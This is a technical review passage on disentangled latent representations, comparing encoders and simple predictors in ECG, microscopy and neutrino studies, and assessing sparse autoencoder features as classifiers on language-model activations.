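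Adding dimensions also tends to raise explicitness. Autoencoders scored 0.72 with 10 dimensions, 0.90 with 100 and 0.93 with 500. Designers can therefore often make a linear predictor sufficient by using more dimensions, but with 500 the sum has too many terms for a person to follow.

To test whether explicitness matters in practice, Eastwood and colleagues trained 30 encoders and used each for 14 simple tasks. Seven tasks were to predict a randomly weighted sum of the factors, and seven were to predict whether one factor was above its median. Explicitness correlated with average performance at 0.96 for linear predictors and 0.88 for forests with trees of limited depth. For linear predictors, disentanglement and completeness correlated much more weakly with performance.

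The 0.96 is probably too high. A linear probe that can read every factor can also read any weighted sum of them, so half of the tasks measure nearly the same thing as explicitness. The encoders also had either 10 or 50 dimensions, and the larger ones may have done better on both measures simply because linear models on them have more weights.

A simple predictor may fail at a task even when explicitness for the factors is high, because the task can depend on how the factors interact. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that future work could measure explicitness for the task directly. This seems especially useful for hospitals, because it requires diagnoses but no factor labels.

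*Latent Verse* (Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit that makes such comparisons easier. It calculates the DCI scores and fits a series of predictors, from linear models to neural networks, to the same latent space. On simulated data, it distinguished three kinds of label: those a simple predictor could predict, those that needed a larger predictor, and those missing from the latent space.

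### A benchmark of 12,000 encoders

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, by Locatello and colleagues, reports the largest test of whether unsupervised training finds the right dimensions. They trained more than 12,000 encoders, each with ten latent dimensions, using six methods, including the β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and both versions of the DIP-VAE. They used seven datasets, four of which were versions of dSprites. For each method and dataset, they tried six strengths of the main penalty, with 50 random seeds for each. The seeds set the random choices during training.

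No method was consistently best. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed. In many cases, a bad setting with a lucky seed scored higher than a good setting with an unlucky one.

It is hard to choose an encoder without labels. A hospital might train 50 encoders with the same settings and get a few good ones, but it would need to identify them. Locatello and colleagues found that measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not clearly help. They also tested whether settings that worked well in one case worked in another. With a new seed but the same dataset and score, the chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the score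 was also different, which is not much better than chance. Zhu and colleagues' later traversal score may help a little.

Most of the disentanglement scores in the benchmark were correlated, but how strongly depended on the dataset. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, the longer version of the work, adds that the scores measure systematically different notions of disentanglement. An encoder that does well on one score could therefore look mediocre on another.

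In the benchmark, stronger penalties generally made the random values drawn during training less correlated, as intended, but made the encoder's means more correlated. This is a problem because the predictor normally uses the means. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, whose penalty applies to the means. Anyone using another method should therefore check the correlations between the means before interpreting a linear predictor's weights.

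### Does disentangling help with later tasks?

Locatello and colleagues tested whether a predictor needs fewer examples when each factor has its own dimension, as many researchers expected. They trained logistic regression and boosted trees to recover the true factors from each latent space, then divided the accuracy with 100 examples by the accuracy with 10,000. Encoders with higher disentanglement scores didn't reliably have higher ratios.

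This result is relevant to the two-part design because logistic regression is simple enough for it, but the ratio is an odd measure. A latent space that gives 30% accuracy with either number of examples gets a perfect ratio of 1, while one that improves from 60% to 90% with more examples gets 0.67, even though it is more accurate at both sizes. The researchers also warn that their encoders often weren't well disentangled, so better encoders might give a different result.

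van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, reached a more favourable conclusion with a harder task. They used puzzles like those in some IQ tests, with pictures in a three-by-three grid and the last one missing. In each row, one or more factors stay the same, so all three objects might have the same colour. The model has to work out which factors these are and choose the missing picture from six options. The researchers trained 360 encoders on images based on dSprites and Shapes3D, and ten puzzle-solving networks on each encoder's output.

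In the first 20,000 training steps, networks generally solved more puzzles if their encoder had a high disentanglement score. The correlation was strongest for two scores that mostly measure whether each dimension encodes only one factor. By 100,000 steps it had largely disappeared, and reconstruction error predicted accuracy better. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the test on Shapes3D with encoders trained on pairs of related images, and again found a benefit only when the puzzle-solving network had trained on few examples.

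"Few" is relative here, because each step used 32 new puzzles, so 20,000 steps amount to 640,000 puzzles. Most medical tasks have far fewer labelled cases, so the studies provide little evidence about learning from a few hundred patients.

In 2024, Nai, Wen and colleagues questioned in *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks* whether disentanglement caused the faster learning. They used the same kinds of puzzles but added 360 encoders trained with BYOL, a method that teaches an encoder to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image. BYOL doesn't encourage separate dimensions for separate factors, yet its best encoders did slightly better than the best VAEs designed to disentangle.

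Nai and colleagues found that a linear model's accuracy in predicting the true factors from the latent space was a better guide to success than disentanglement. Among encoders closely matched on this accuracy, disentanglement brought little extra benefit. They argue that the earlier study underestimated the accuracy of the linear models, which made disentanglement look more important than it was. The two explanations are easy to confuse because encoders with high disentanglement scores also tend to make the factors easy to predict.

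I find this account the more convincing one, but it bears only weakly on the two-part design.

The models that solved the puzzles were relation networks, which compare every pair of pictures before scoring an answer, and transformers, the type of network behind large language models. Nobody could follow either model's calculation by hand. Both can also undo a mixture like encoder B's in their first layer, so they hardly need separate dimensions. Even when a linear predictor is accurate without separate dimensions, it still needs them for each contribution to correspond to one factor.

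### From synthetic shapes to microscope images

In *Disentangled representations of microscopy images*, Dapueto, Pastore and colleagues (2025) tested whether an encoder could learn factors from synthetic images and then apply them to real ones. They made a version of dSprites with five textures and seven colours, and trained a VAE on pairs of images that differed in one factor. They then trained it further on unlabelled microscope images of plankton, yeast and human cells.

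The VAE didn't receive the images directly. A large pretrained network called DINO first turned each image into 768 features, and the VAE reduced these to ten latent dimensions. To measure the cost of this step, the researchers also trained the same kinds of classifiers on the 768 features. The accuracies were:

| Images | Ten dimensions, boosted trees | Ten dimensions, neural network | 768 features, boosted trees | 768 features, neural network |
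|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lensless (plankton) | 93.6% | 94.6% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| WHOI15 (plankton) | 60.7% | 63.2% | 84.7% | 97.2% |
| Vacuoles (yeast) | 90.5% | 90.0% | 94.5% | 97.5% |
| Sipakmed (human cells) | 71.2% | 73.0% | 92.1% | 95.0% |

On Lensless and the yeast images, the loss was about 4 to 7 percentage points, which might be acceptable in return for a list of ten numbers. On WHOI15, it was 24 points with boosted trees and 34 with the neural network. Dapueto and colleagues suggest that WHOI15 needs more factors, partly because some of its images contain several cells. The loss of 21 to 22 points on the human cells is also large, though they single out only WHOI15. An older method that used hand-designed measurements of the nucleus and the rest of the cell reached 78.9% on the human cell images, better than the ten learned dimensions.

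The comparison can't show how much of the loss in accuracy comes from disentangling, because the VAE also cut 768 numbers to ten. A fairer control would compress the features to ten dimensions without trying to separate the factors. The classifiers also weren't simple. The neural network had two hidden layers of 256 units, so a plain weighted sum of the same ten dimensions would probably have been even less accurate.

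No one had labelled the factors in the microscope images, so after the extra training the researchers encoded the synthetic pictures again and scored the new encodings. The DCI disentanglement score fell from 0.44 to between 0.33 and 0.41, depending on the microscope dataset. A score combining disentanglement and completeness fell less, from 0.55 to between 0.51 and 0.54. The encoder seems to have kept much of its ability to separate factors in synthetic pictures, but it could still mix factors that appear only in real cells.

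For Lensless, some of the dimensions' names could be checked against measurements of the real images. The size dimension, which runs from large to small, correlated at −0.91 with the organism's area. The colour dimension correlated at −0.72 with the average amount of red, and the shape dimension correlated more weakly with solidity, a measure of how few dents an outline has. The name "size" is therefore well supported, but "shape" needs more evidence, and one number may not be enough to describe the shape of a plankton cell.

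The named dimensions were useful in one small experiment with *Arcella*, a species left out of the training images. The classifier confidently labelled it as another species, *Euplotes*. In the latent space, the average *Arcella* image was close to the centre of the *Euplotes* group in colour (a distance of 0.18) and size (0.27), but much further in texture (0.95) and shape (1.42). Those distances would give a biologist a good reason to look at the image again.

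## What the design costs in medical prediction

The tests on microscope images couldn't show which part of the design reduced accuracy. Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025) measured the losses step by step in *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*. They used electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin.

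The main dataset has 1,169,387 ECGs from 189,542 patients at a hospital in Boston. Another 2,202,555 ECGs, from primary care in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, helped train the encoder. A standard recording lasts ten seconds. A program lined up the heartbeats in each recording and took the median voltage at each moment, which gave one typical beat lasting 1.2 seconds. A normal beat has a small P wave when the heart's upper chambers contract, a tall QRS complex when the main chambers contract, and a T wave when they recover.

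The encoder was a β-VAE whose capacity rose during training. It learned without labels, and 80 of its latent dimensions carried information. Different models then estimated each patient's age, sex and risk of dying within five years. Doctors already know a patient's age and sex, but these tasks have reliable labels and are hard to do by looking at an ECG.

### Six models on the same patients

The ResNets in this table are deep networks whose computations nobody can follow by hand. The multilayer perceptron is a smaller neural network with two hidden layers. SCAN is a model that links labels to latent dimensions in both directions.

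| Model | Input | Age error (years) | Sex (AUROC) | Mortality (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Ten-second ECG | 7.50 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| ResNet | Median beat | 7.60 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| ResNet | Reconstructed median beat | 8.33 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 80 latent dimensions | 8.38 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Linear model | 80 latent dimensions | 10.04 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| SCAN | 80 latent dimensions | 10.76 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

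Always guessing the average age would give an error of about 13 years, so the linear model learns something useful. But it improves on that baseline by only a little over half as much as the ResNet does on the same median beats. For mortality, given one patient who died within five years and one who survived, the ResNet on median beats assigns the higher risk to the survivor 16% of the time, compared with 24% for the linear model.

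Reducing a ten-second recording to one median beat hardly affected predictions of age and sex, but it lowered the AUROC for mortality from 0.87 to 0.84. A median beat leaves out variation between beats and occasional abnormal beats, both of which can be signs of disease. This information is lost before encoding, but interpretability is part of the reason for using a single beat. According to Patlatzoglou and colleagues, VAEs trained on whole recordings learn patterns that span several beats and are hard to interpret.

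The encoder also discards some useful information. Training a ResNet on reconstructed beats instead of the originals raised the age error from 7.60 to 8.33 years. The decoder builds each reconstruction from the latent dimensions alone, so the multilayer perceptron had at least as much information as this ResNet, and it did about as well. The reconstructions were extremely good by the usual measures, with a typical error of 0.006 millivolts and a correlation with the originals that rounds to 1.00, but even reconstructions this close can lack details that help to predict death.

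To test how much a network relies on those details, Patlatzoglou and colleagues gave reconstructed beats to the ResNet they had trained on original ones. Its performance fell by 9.15% on average. The ResNet trained on reconstructions did about as well on original beats as on reconstructed ones, and its predictions for the two versions had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.85 for the network trained on originals. The researchers see this as a sign of robustness, which seems too generous because a network that never learned to use certain details will naturally ignore them when they are restored. The test provides little evidence about how the network would handle other disturbances, such as a badly placed electrode.

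Some of the discarded details may not be worth keeping. They could come from pacemakers or muscle activity, and might be related to the labels only by coincidence. If so, a model that ignores them could predict better at another hospital. All the figures in the table come from Boston patients, so they can't show whether it would.

### Why the linear predictor loses the most

Most of the loss in performance comes from the simpler predictor. The linear model's age error is 2.44 years higher than that of the ResNet on median beats, and replacing the multilayer perceptron with a linear model on the same 80 dimensions accounts for 1.66 of those years. It also accounts for 0.07 of the 0.09 lost in predicting sex and 0.05 of the 0.08 lost in predicting mortality. The latent dimensions contain information that a weighted sum can't use, so in the previous section's terms, their explicitness for these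 tasks is low.

Patlatzoglou and colleagues take the gap as evidence that the factors are entangled. They may be right, but other causes would produce the same gap. The relationship between a factor and the label may be curved. For example, an unusually slow heart rate and an unusually fast one can both be dangerous. Factors may also interact, so that a low QRS complex has a different meaning in a patient with a normal rhythm than in one whose main chambers contract out of step. In both cases, a linear model would fall short even if the encoder had recovered every factor perfectly.

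Some kinds of entanglement also produce no gap, because a linear predictor loses no accuracy on encoder B's mixtures. The gap between the two predictors therefore isn't a reliable measure of disentanglement, whether it is large or small.

The study doesn't include an additive model, which would fit one curve for each dimension and help separate these explanations. If such a model closed most of the gap, the main problem would be curved relationships, and doctors could have a more accurate model that was still fairly easy to read. If it closed very little of the gap, the cause would have to be interactions or mixing.

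It does include encoders with different capacities, which show how much a shorter list of dimensions would cost:

| Capacity (nats) | Informative dimensions | Age error, linear | Age error, perceptron | Mortality, linear | Mortality, perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 18 | 10.85 | 9.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 23 | 10.49 | 9.29 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 29 | 10.17 | 8.93 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 51 | 10.07 | 8.52 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
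| 250 | 80 | 10.04 | 8.38 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The last encoder also trained on the Brazilian ECGs. Going from 18 dimensions to 80 reduced the perceptron's age error by 1.33 years but the linear model's by only 0.81. It raised the linear model's AUROC for mortality by just 0.01, so anyone who has already accepted a linear predictor for mortality would lose almost nothing by using 18 dimensions. A doctor couldn't follow a sum of 80 contributions but might manage 18 with practice.

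### SCAN and the typical ECG for a label

A doctor can see from a linear model how the score would change if one dimension changed, but not what the ECG of a typical 80-year-old looks like. Patlatzoglou and colleagues used the symbol-concept association network (SCAN), which Higgins and colleagues had developed for images, to show what such an ECG looks like.

SCAN is another VAE, but its input is a label such as age. Its encoder turns the label y into a bell curve for each of the 80 latent dimensions, and its decoder tries to recover the label from values drawn from those curves. The β-VAE for ECGs stays fixed. For a patient with ECG x and label y, training maximises

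E[log p(y|z)] − β · KL(q(z|y) ‖ p(z)) − λ · KL(q(z|x) ‖ q(z|y)).

The first two terms are those of an ordinary β-VAE for labels. The third, with λ set to 10, penalises SCAN if its curves for the label are far from the β-VAE's curves for the patient's ECG. Many patients share a label, so one set of curves has to fit all of them. With the third term alone, the best centre for each curve would be the average latent value of all patients with that label, and the curve would be wide where those patients differ a lot.

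After training, we can enter an age, take the centres of SCAN's curves and pass them through the β-VAE's decoder to draw an ECG. As the age rises, the intervals within the beat get longer and the QRS complex gets lower. As the risk of death rises, the QRS complex gets broader, the T wave flattens or turns upside down, and the P wave becomes hard to see. These changes match what cardiologists already knew, which gives us some confidence in the latent space.

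However, the pictures show groups of patients, and groups can differ for several reasons. In SCAN's drawings, the main direction of the heart's electrical signal shifts to the left with both age and risk of death. Older people are more likely to die within five years, so the typical high-risk ECG partly reflects age. Patlatzoglou and colleagues warn about this and suggest training SCAN on several labels together to study how the labels are related.

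SCAN was the least accurate of the six models, and its decoder is a neural network with 53,761 parameters, so the calculation isn't simple either. The poor accuracy may come from training the decoder on values drawn from the label's curves, which treat the dimensions as independent for a given label. If two dimensions rise together in real patients, the decoder may count the same evidence twice. A linear model learns from the patients' own values, so it can reduce one of the weights to compensate. It probably makes more sense to predict with the linear model and use SCAN only for its pictures.

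### Why FactorECG seemed to cost nothing

Three years earlier, van de Leur, Bos and colleagues (2022), in *Inherently explainable deep neural network-based interpretation of electrocardiograms using variational auto-encoders*, had reached a much more favourable conclusion. They trained a β-VAE on 1,144,331 median beats from 251,473 patients in Utrecht. It had 32 latent dimensions, which they called the FactorECG, and they judged from traversals that 21 of them were needed to rebuild the ECG. They then compared predictors on these dimensions with a deep network:

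| Task | Predictor on the FactorECG | AUROC | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ECG diagnoses | Logistic regression | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Reduced ejection fraction | Boosted trees | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Death within one year | Boosted trees | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Ejection fraction is the share of blood that leaves the heart's main pumping chamber with each beat, and here "reduced" means below 35%. Van de Leur, Hassink and van Es (2022) defended the method in a letter, *Variational auto-encoders improve explainability over currently employed heatmap methods*, writing that separating the encoder from the predictor does not reduce predictive performance.

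The choice of predictor explains much of the disagreement. For ejection fraction and mortality, the Utrecht team used boosted trees because they wanted the highest accuracy, and explained them with SHAP, a post-hoc method that gives each dimension a share of the prediction. The letter counts these trees among "simpler interpretable statistical models", but a large set of trees isn't low-complexity in the sense used here. These two results are therefore comparable to those of the Boston study's perceptron, not its linear model, and on that comparison the studies are much closer. The Boston perceptron was 0.02 below the ResNet on median beats for sex and 0.03 below it for mortality, while the Utrecht trees were 0.01 below their deep network on one task and 0.01 above it on the other.

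The baselines differ too. The Utrecht deep network also received median beats, so the comparison doesn't show what a network could have learned from the full ten seconds. The network also may not have been very strong at predicting mortality, where the trees had a small lead. The latent dimensions are calculated only from the median beat, so an ideal network given the same beats would do at least as well as the trees. But the paper lists age among the predictors of death, which could also explain the lead if the trees received age as an extra input.

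Only the first row of the table tests a linear predictor, and the loss there was just 0.02. The task was probably easier for a weighted sum because cardiologists define many standard diagnoses by large, visible features of the beat, such as a wide QRS complex, and a VAE has to encode such features to reconstruct the beat well. The method did noticeably worse than the deep network on two diagnoses that depend on the height of the QRS complex, which the VAE didn't always reproduce correctly. The test set had only 965 patients, and the rarest diagnosis occurred in 0.1% of them, or about one person.

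Better reconstruction can't explain the Utrecht results, because reconstructed beats there had an average correlation of 0.90 with the originals, lower than in Boston. The correlation was only 0.62 to 0.70 for ECGs that suggested a heart attack and for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, so traversals may be least reliable for the patients who most need a correct explanation.

The explanations showed that one of the model's important signs of reduced ejection fraction was ST elevation, a raised section after the QRS complex that can indicate a heart attack in progress. Van de Leur and colleagues concluded that the model was partly detecting acute heart attacks. Such patients are common in large hospitals but not in the general population, so the model might do worse as a screening test.

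Dimensions that seem to do nothing may still matter for prediction. In a later study, *Deep representation learning of electrocardiogram reveals biological insights in cardiac phenotypes*, Yeung, van de Leur and colleagues (2025) adapted the encoder to about 41,600 volunteers from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Eleven of the 32 dimensions hardly varied, with variances below 0.001, and were more correlated with other dimensions than the remaining 21 were. Yet one of them, factor 18, was among the strongest predictors of the mass and wall thickness of the left ventricle once the researchers had put all dimensions on the same scale. A doctor could therefore see a large contribution from factor 18 but almost no change in the ECG in its traversal.

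Other studies use more complex predictors. Kolk, Ruipérez-Campillo and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic prediction of malignant ventricular arrhythmias using neural networks*, combined 16 VAE dimensions with clinical data in a random forest. *ECG Latent Feature Extraction with Autoencoders for Downstream Prediction Tasks* (2025) uses boosted trees. Taeb and colleagues did use a linear predictor for CLAP on chest X-rays, but they compared it with another VAE-based model, so their result doesn't show how much predictive performance the design loses relative to an ordinary deep network.

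### Compared with what doctors already measure

A hospital that insists on an explainable model might otherwise use standard ECG measurements, such as heart rate and QRS length. The two-part design seems to predict better than these. In linear models fitted by Yeung and colleagues, the latent dimensions explained more of the variation in every heart MRI measurement they tested than the standard ECG measurements did. Sieliwonczyk, Sau and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised feature extraction using deep learning empowers discovery of genetic determinants*, trained a different VAE on more than a million Boston ECGs. Its 20 dimensions were nearly uncorrelated, and regression models using them generally predicted heart ultrasound measurements and heart disease in new patients better than models using standard measurements.

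Part of this gain may come from having more inputs, since Sieliwonczyk and colleagues compared their 20 dimensions with only a handful of standard measurements in the Boston data. The gain also doesn't make every task feasible. In Yeung and colleagues' study, a linear model with all 32 dimensions, age and sex explained only about 14% of the variation in ejection fraction. Recognising a failing heart is much easier than ranking mostly healthy ones, so this result is consistent with the AUROC of 0.90 in Utrecht.

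### Using the dimensions to explain another network

Researchers can avoid the loss of accuracy by keeping the deep network for predictions and using the latent dimensions only to explain it. Liang, Sau and colleagues (2025) did this for leaking heart valves in *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography to predict regurgitant valvular heart diseases*. They developed their networks on 988,618 pairs of ECGs and heart ultrasound scans from Shanghai. The networks diagnosed existing leaks and predicted which patients would develop a moderate or severe one.

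The team then trained a VAE on median beats and fitted a linear regression from its dimensions to the network's predictions. They drew traversals for the three dimensions with the largest t-values (a weight divided by its standard error). A broad QRS complex was important for all three valves studied. The P wave mattered for the two valves between the upper and main chambers, but not for the aortic valve. These findings make medical sense, because leaks in those two valves often accompany changes in the upper chambers.

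This is a post-hoc explanation, and the linear regression is a surrogate of the kind Rudin criticises. Its value depends on how well it fits the network's predictions. If the regression explained 90% of the variation in those predictions, its three main dimensions might be a reasonable summary, but at 30% it would miss most of what determines them. The paper's methods and results don't give this figure. The t-values can't replace it, because they grow with the number of patients. With 34,000 ECGs, a dimension could have a t-value of 20 and account for only about 1% of the variation that the other dimensions leave unexplained.

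Even a close fit could attribute predictions to the wrong feature. The network received the full ten seconds of each ECG, while the VAE received only median beats. In atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder, the beats come at irregular intervals and the P waves disappear. If the network recognised these patients by their irregular rhythm, the regression would attribute its predictions to the P wave instead, because median beats don't contain the rhythm. Liang and colleagues also averaged the median beats of the 10,000 ECGs with the highest predicted risk and the 10,000 with the lowest. This is a useful check on the traversals, but it wouldn't show the rhythm either.

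Using a surrogate therefore risks unfaithful explanations rather than less accurate predictions. Ordinary tests reveal a loss of accuracy, but readers won't know that a surrogate fits the original model poorly unless researchers report it.

### Whether doctors decide better

An explanation could be worth some loss of accuracy if it helped doctors notice wrong predictions. Patlatzoglou and colleagues, van de Leur and colleagues, and Liang and colleagues don't report testing whether doctors make better decisions with these explanations. They report that the highlighted features agree with medical knowledge, but this doesn't show that doctors would use them well. A familiar feature could make a doctor too confident in a wrong prediction.

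Such a test would give doctors the same predictions, some of them wrong, with and without the contributions and traversals, and compare their decisions. Trials of ECG models are feasible. Patlatzoglou and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Lin and colleagues in which alerts from an ECG model reduced deaths. They also suggest that where accuracy matters most, carefully testing a model's results may be a better safeguard than requiring the model to be explainable.

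## Linear and tree classifiers on sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have more than 100,000 features, but a readable classifier can use only a few of them. A doctor would struggle to follow a sum of even 80 ECG dimensions. To build such a classifier, researchers run labelled texts through a language model, record the activations at one layer and encode them with an SAE, often one that someone else trained. They then choose k features and fit a logistic regression or a small decision tree to the labels. The language model and the SAE stay fixed.

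A language model splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a separate activation vector for each one. Each feature therefore has one value per token, but the classifier needs a single value per feature for the whole text. Some researchers use only the values at the last token, because the model has processed the whole text by then. Others pool the values across tokens, for example by adding them up.

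Adding up a feature's values across tokens makes it possible to trace a linear classifier's score back to places in the text. Suppose a feature for explosives has a weight of 0.9 in a classifier of harmful prompts. If the feature is active on two tokens, with values of 0.8 and 1.2, it contributes 1.8 to the score, and 1.08 of that comes from the second token. However, the value at a token also depends on the surrounding text. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes this problem in its tool for inspecting features. A user can copy a passage that activated a feature and test it alone, but the feature may respond differently because the rest of the text is missing.

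The choice of k features matters as much as the weights. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, took the features with the largest values of

|average zⱼ in class 1 − average zⱼ in class 0|.

This rule favours features with large values. If one feature averages 50 in the first class and 48 in the second, with a standard deviation of 10, the difference is 2 and the classes overlap almost completely. If another averages 1.0 and 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.4, it separates the classes far better, but its difference is only 0.8. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation would avoid this.

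With few labelled texts, any such rule will also choose some features by luck. Suppose 10,000 useless features are each active in 10% of texts. With ten texts per class, about 90 of them would be active in at least four texts from one class and in none from the other. The decoy test that Enkhbayar used on film reviews is meant to catch such features, but the paper gives the classifier's accuracy (77.4%) only on its training reviews, so it doesn't show how well the chosen features work on new ones.

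### Whether SAE features predict better than raw activations

The usual alternative is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on the activations. It is mathematically as simple as a linear classifier on SAE features, but its inputs don't have interpretable labels. A classifier on SAE features might also be more accurate when there are few labeled examples. If the SAE already has a feature for the right concept, the classifier only has to learn one large weight instead of the thousands of small weights a probe has to learn.

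In 2024 a team at Anthropic, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, published some early work on this idea. They asked readers to treat it like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting. Two larger studies followed in 2025 and reached different conclusions. The more favourable one was by Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. The main designs were:

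| | Gallifant and colleagues | Kantamneni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Jailbreaks, harmful prompts, toxic language | 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as spotting front-page headlines |
| Language models | Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) | Gemma 2 (9 billion), with checks on Llama 3.1 |
| Tokens used | All of them, added up | The last one |
| Features in the classifier | All of them, 16,000 to 131,000 | 16 or 128 |
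| Compared with | Word counts, and a linear probe on the last token | Five methods on the last token's activations |
| Result | SAE features often better | No average gain |

Gallifant and colleagues measured performance by the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. Their SAE classifiers scored above 0.8 on average, and above 0.85 with the larger models. For toxic language in English, the score could exceed 0.99. Their preferred version counts a feature as present if its values add up to more than 1 over the text, and as absent otherwise. For example, a feature with a value of 0.6 on two tokens would count as present, but one with a single value of 0.9 would not. Longer texts may therefore have more features present just because of their length.

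The comparison isn't quite fair to the probe, because the SAE classifier received information from every token and the probe only from the last. An insult in the first sentence of a long message may barely affect the last token's activations. The SAE classifier also isn't low-complexity. About 100 features are active on each token, so a 50-token prompt could have as many as 5,000 active features, each with its own weight.

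Kantamneni and colleagues gave SAE classifiers and existing methods the same token, and tested whether a researcher who already has good methods would benefit from adding SAE classifiers. The existing methods were logistic regression on the activations, logistic regression on their principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and small neural networks. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its AUROC on new examples. They did this once with SAE classifiers among the options and once without.

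With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE classifier performed best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average AUROC on new examples fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder in ways that might favour SAEs, by training on as few as two examples, making one class as rare as 5%, or assigning random wrong labels to up to half of the examples. SAE classifiers gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions.

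They also did worse than probes when the new examples differed in kind from the training examples. In eight such tests, the researchers made changes such as translating the texts, altering the spelling of names, or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. This is perhaps the most disappointing result, because a change of language should affect a classifier based on the right concept less than one based on superficial cues.

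Kantamneni and colleagues tested pooling separately and found that it helped SAE classifiers, but most of the advantage disappeared when they compared these classifiers with a probe that also used every token and learned how much attention to give each one. In an earlier blog post, Kantamneni and Engels had argued that probing could be a real use for SAEs, but they later changed the title and reported that their results had become "substantially more negative". In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers write that promising results for SAEs misled them several times, until they looked harder for a strong baseline.

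Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar result in 2025. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, using test prompts unlike those in the training data. Linear probes did better than SAEs, and the team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research for the time being. The two negative studies share some authors, so they aren't fully independent. But detecting harmful intent is an important practical test, and it is one of the areas where Gallifant and colleagues reported success.

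In their October 2026 survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that these results need not conflict, because the studies compared SAEs with different baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues' tests show that a stronger baseline can remove most of an apparent gain. But Lamsiyah and colleagues also warn against attributing the whole disagreement to the baselines. Both teams tried pooling, and they differed in their data, classifiers and ways of choosing features. Settling the matter would require comparing Gallifant and colleagues' classifier with an attention-based probe on the same texts.

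One objection to the negative results, raised in the discussion of *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, is that the team used the same layer for every task. A concept may be a single feature at one layer and spread over many at another, and that spread hurts a classifier with 16 features more than a probe that uses everything. The team had also chosen the layer because the ordinary methods worked best there. The objection is reasonable, but the choice of layer probably didn't decide the average result. The team used the 20th layer, which is also the middle layer that Gallifant and colleagues tested in this model, and Gallifant's team usually got its best SAE results from middle layers.

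Kantamneni and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of features, so limiting a classifier to 16 features makes it easier to follow but less accurate.

### The same features can matter to one output and not to another

The weights of an SAE classifier show which features the classifier uses, but not whether the language model uses the same features when it writes an answer. A physics study that attached two different outputs to one network illustrates the difference.

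*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides et al., 2026) studies PolarBERT, a network for data from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. PolarBERT summarises each event in 256 numbers, and a small output network uses them to predict the direction the neutrino came from. The researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 features on the summaries of simulated events, whose true directions they knew. They considered a feature validated only if it predicted a physical property on new events and still did so among events with similar brightness, direction and number of light pulses.

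A few features passed. The strongest was active for bright events with little noise and separated them from dim, noisy events with an AUROC of 0.91, or 0.79 after matching. No single feature passed as a predictor of the error in PolarBERT's direction estimates, but a linear probe on all 256 numbers separated the quarter of events with the largest errors from the quarter with the smallest with an AUROC of 0.925.

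Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues recognise that one feature against a weighted sum of 256 numbers is an unequal comparison. The result suggests that information about the error is spread out, so an explanation that named only one or two features would leave out much of it. It doesn't show that a classifier using 20 features would fail.

They then trained a second output network to predict the size of the error from the same 256 numbers. They removed features from the summary and measured the effect on both outputs:

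| Features removed | Change in direction error | Predicted error multiplied by about |
|---|---|---|
| The bright, low-noise feature | +0.03° | 1.36 |
| That feature and a related one | +0.03° | 1.38 |
| 194 features that are more active in low-noise events | −0.02° | 2.18 |
| 135 features that are more active in noisy events | −0.01° | 0.92 |

(The multiplier applies to the predicted error in degrees plus one.) For comparison, removing unrelated features changed the direction error by about 0.02°, and replacing the whole summary with an average summary changed the predicted direction by 56°. The direction output therefore made almost no use of features that a classifier could read easily, while the error output depended on them. A classifier's success at detecting bright events would have been misleading evidence that PolarBERT used brightness features to find directions.

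The same could happen with a language model. A classifier might detect toxic language accurately from an SAE's features even if the model ignores those features when it decides whether to refuse a request. To find out, researchers have to change the features inside the model and watch its answers. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping the part of the activations that the SAE fails to rebuild. If h is the original activation vector, z the features, z′ the changed features and D the SAE's dictionary, the model should continue from

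h′ = h + D(z′ − z).

If researchers used the SAE's reconstruction instead, they would also remove whatever the SAE failed to capture, and couldn't tell which change affected the answer.

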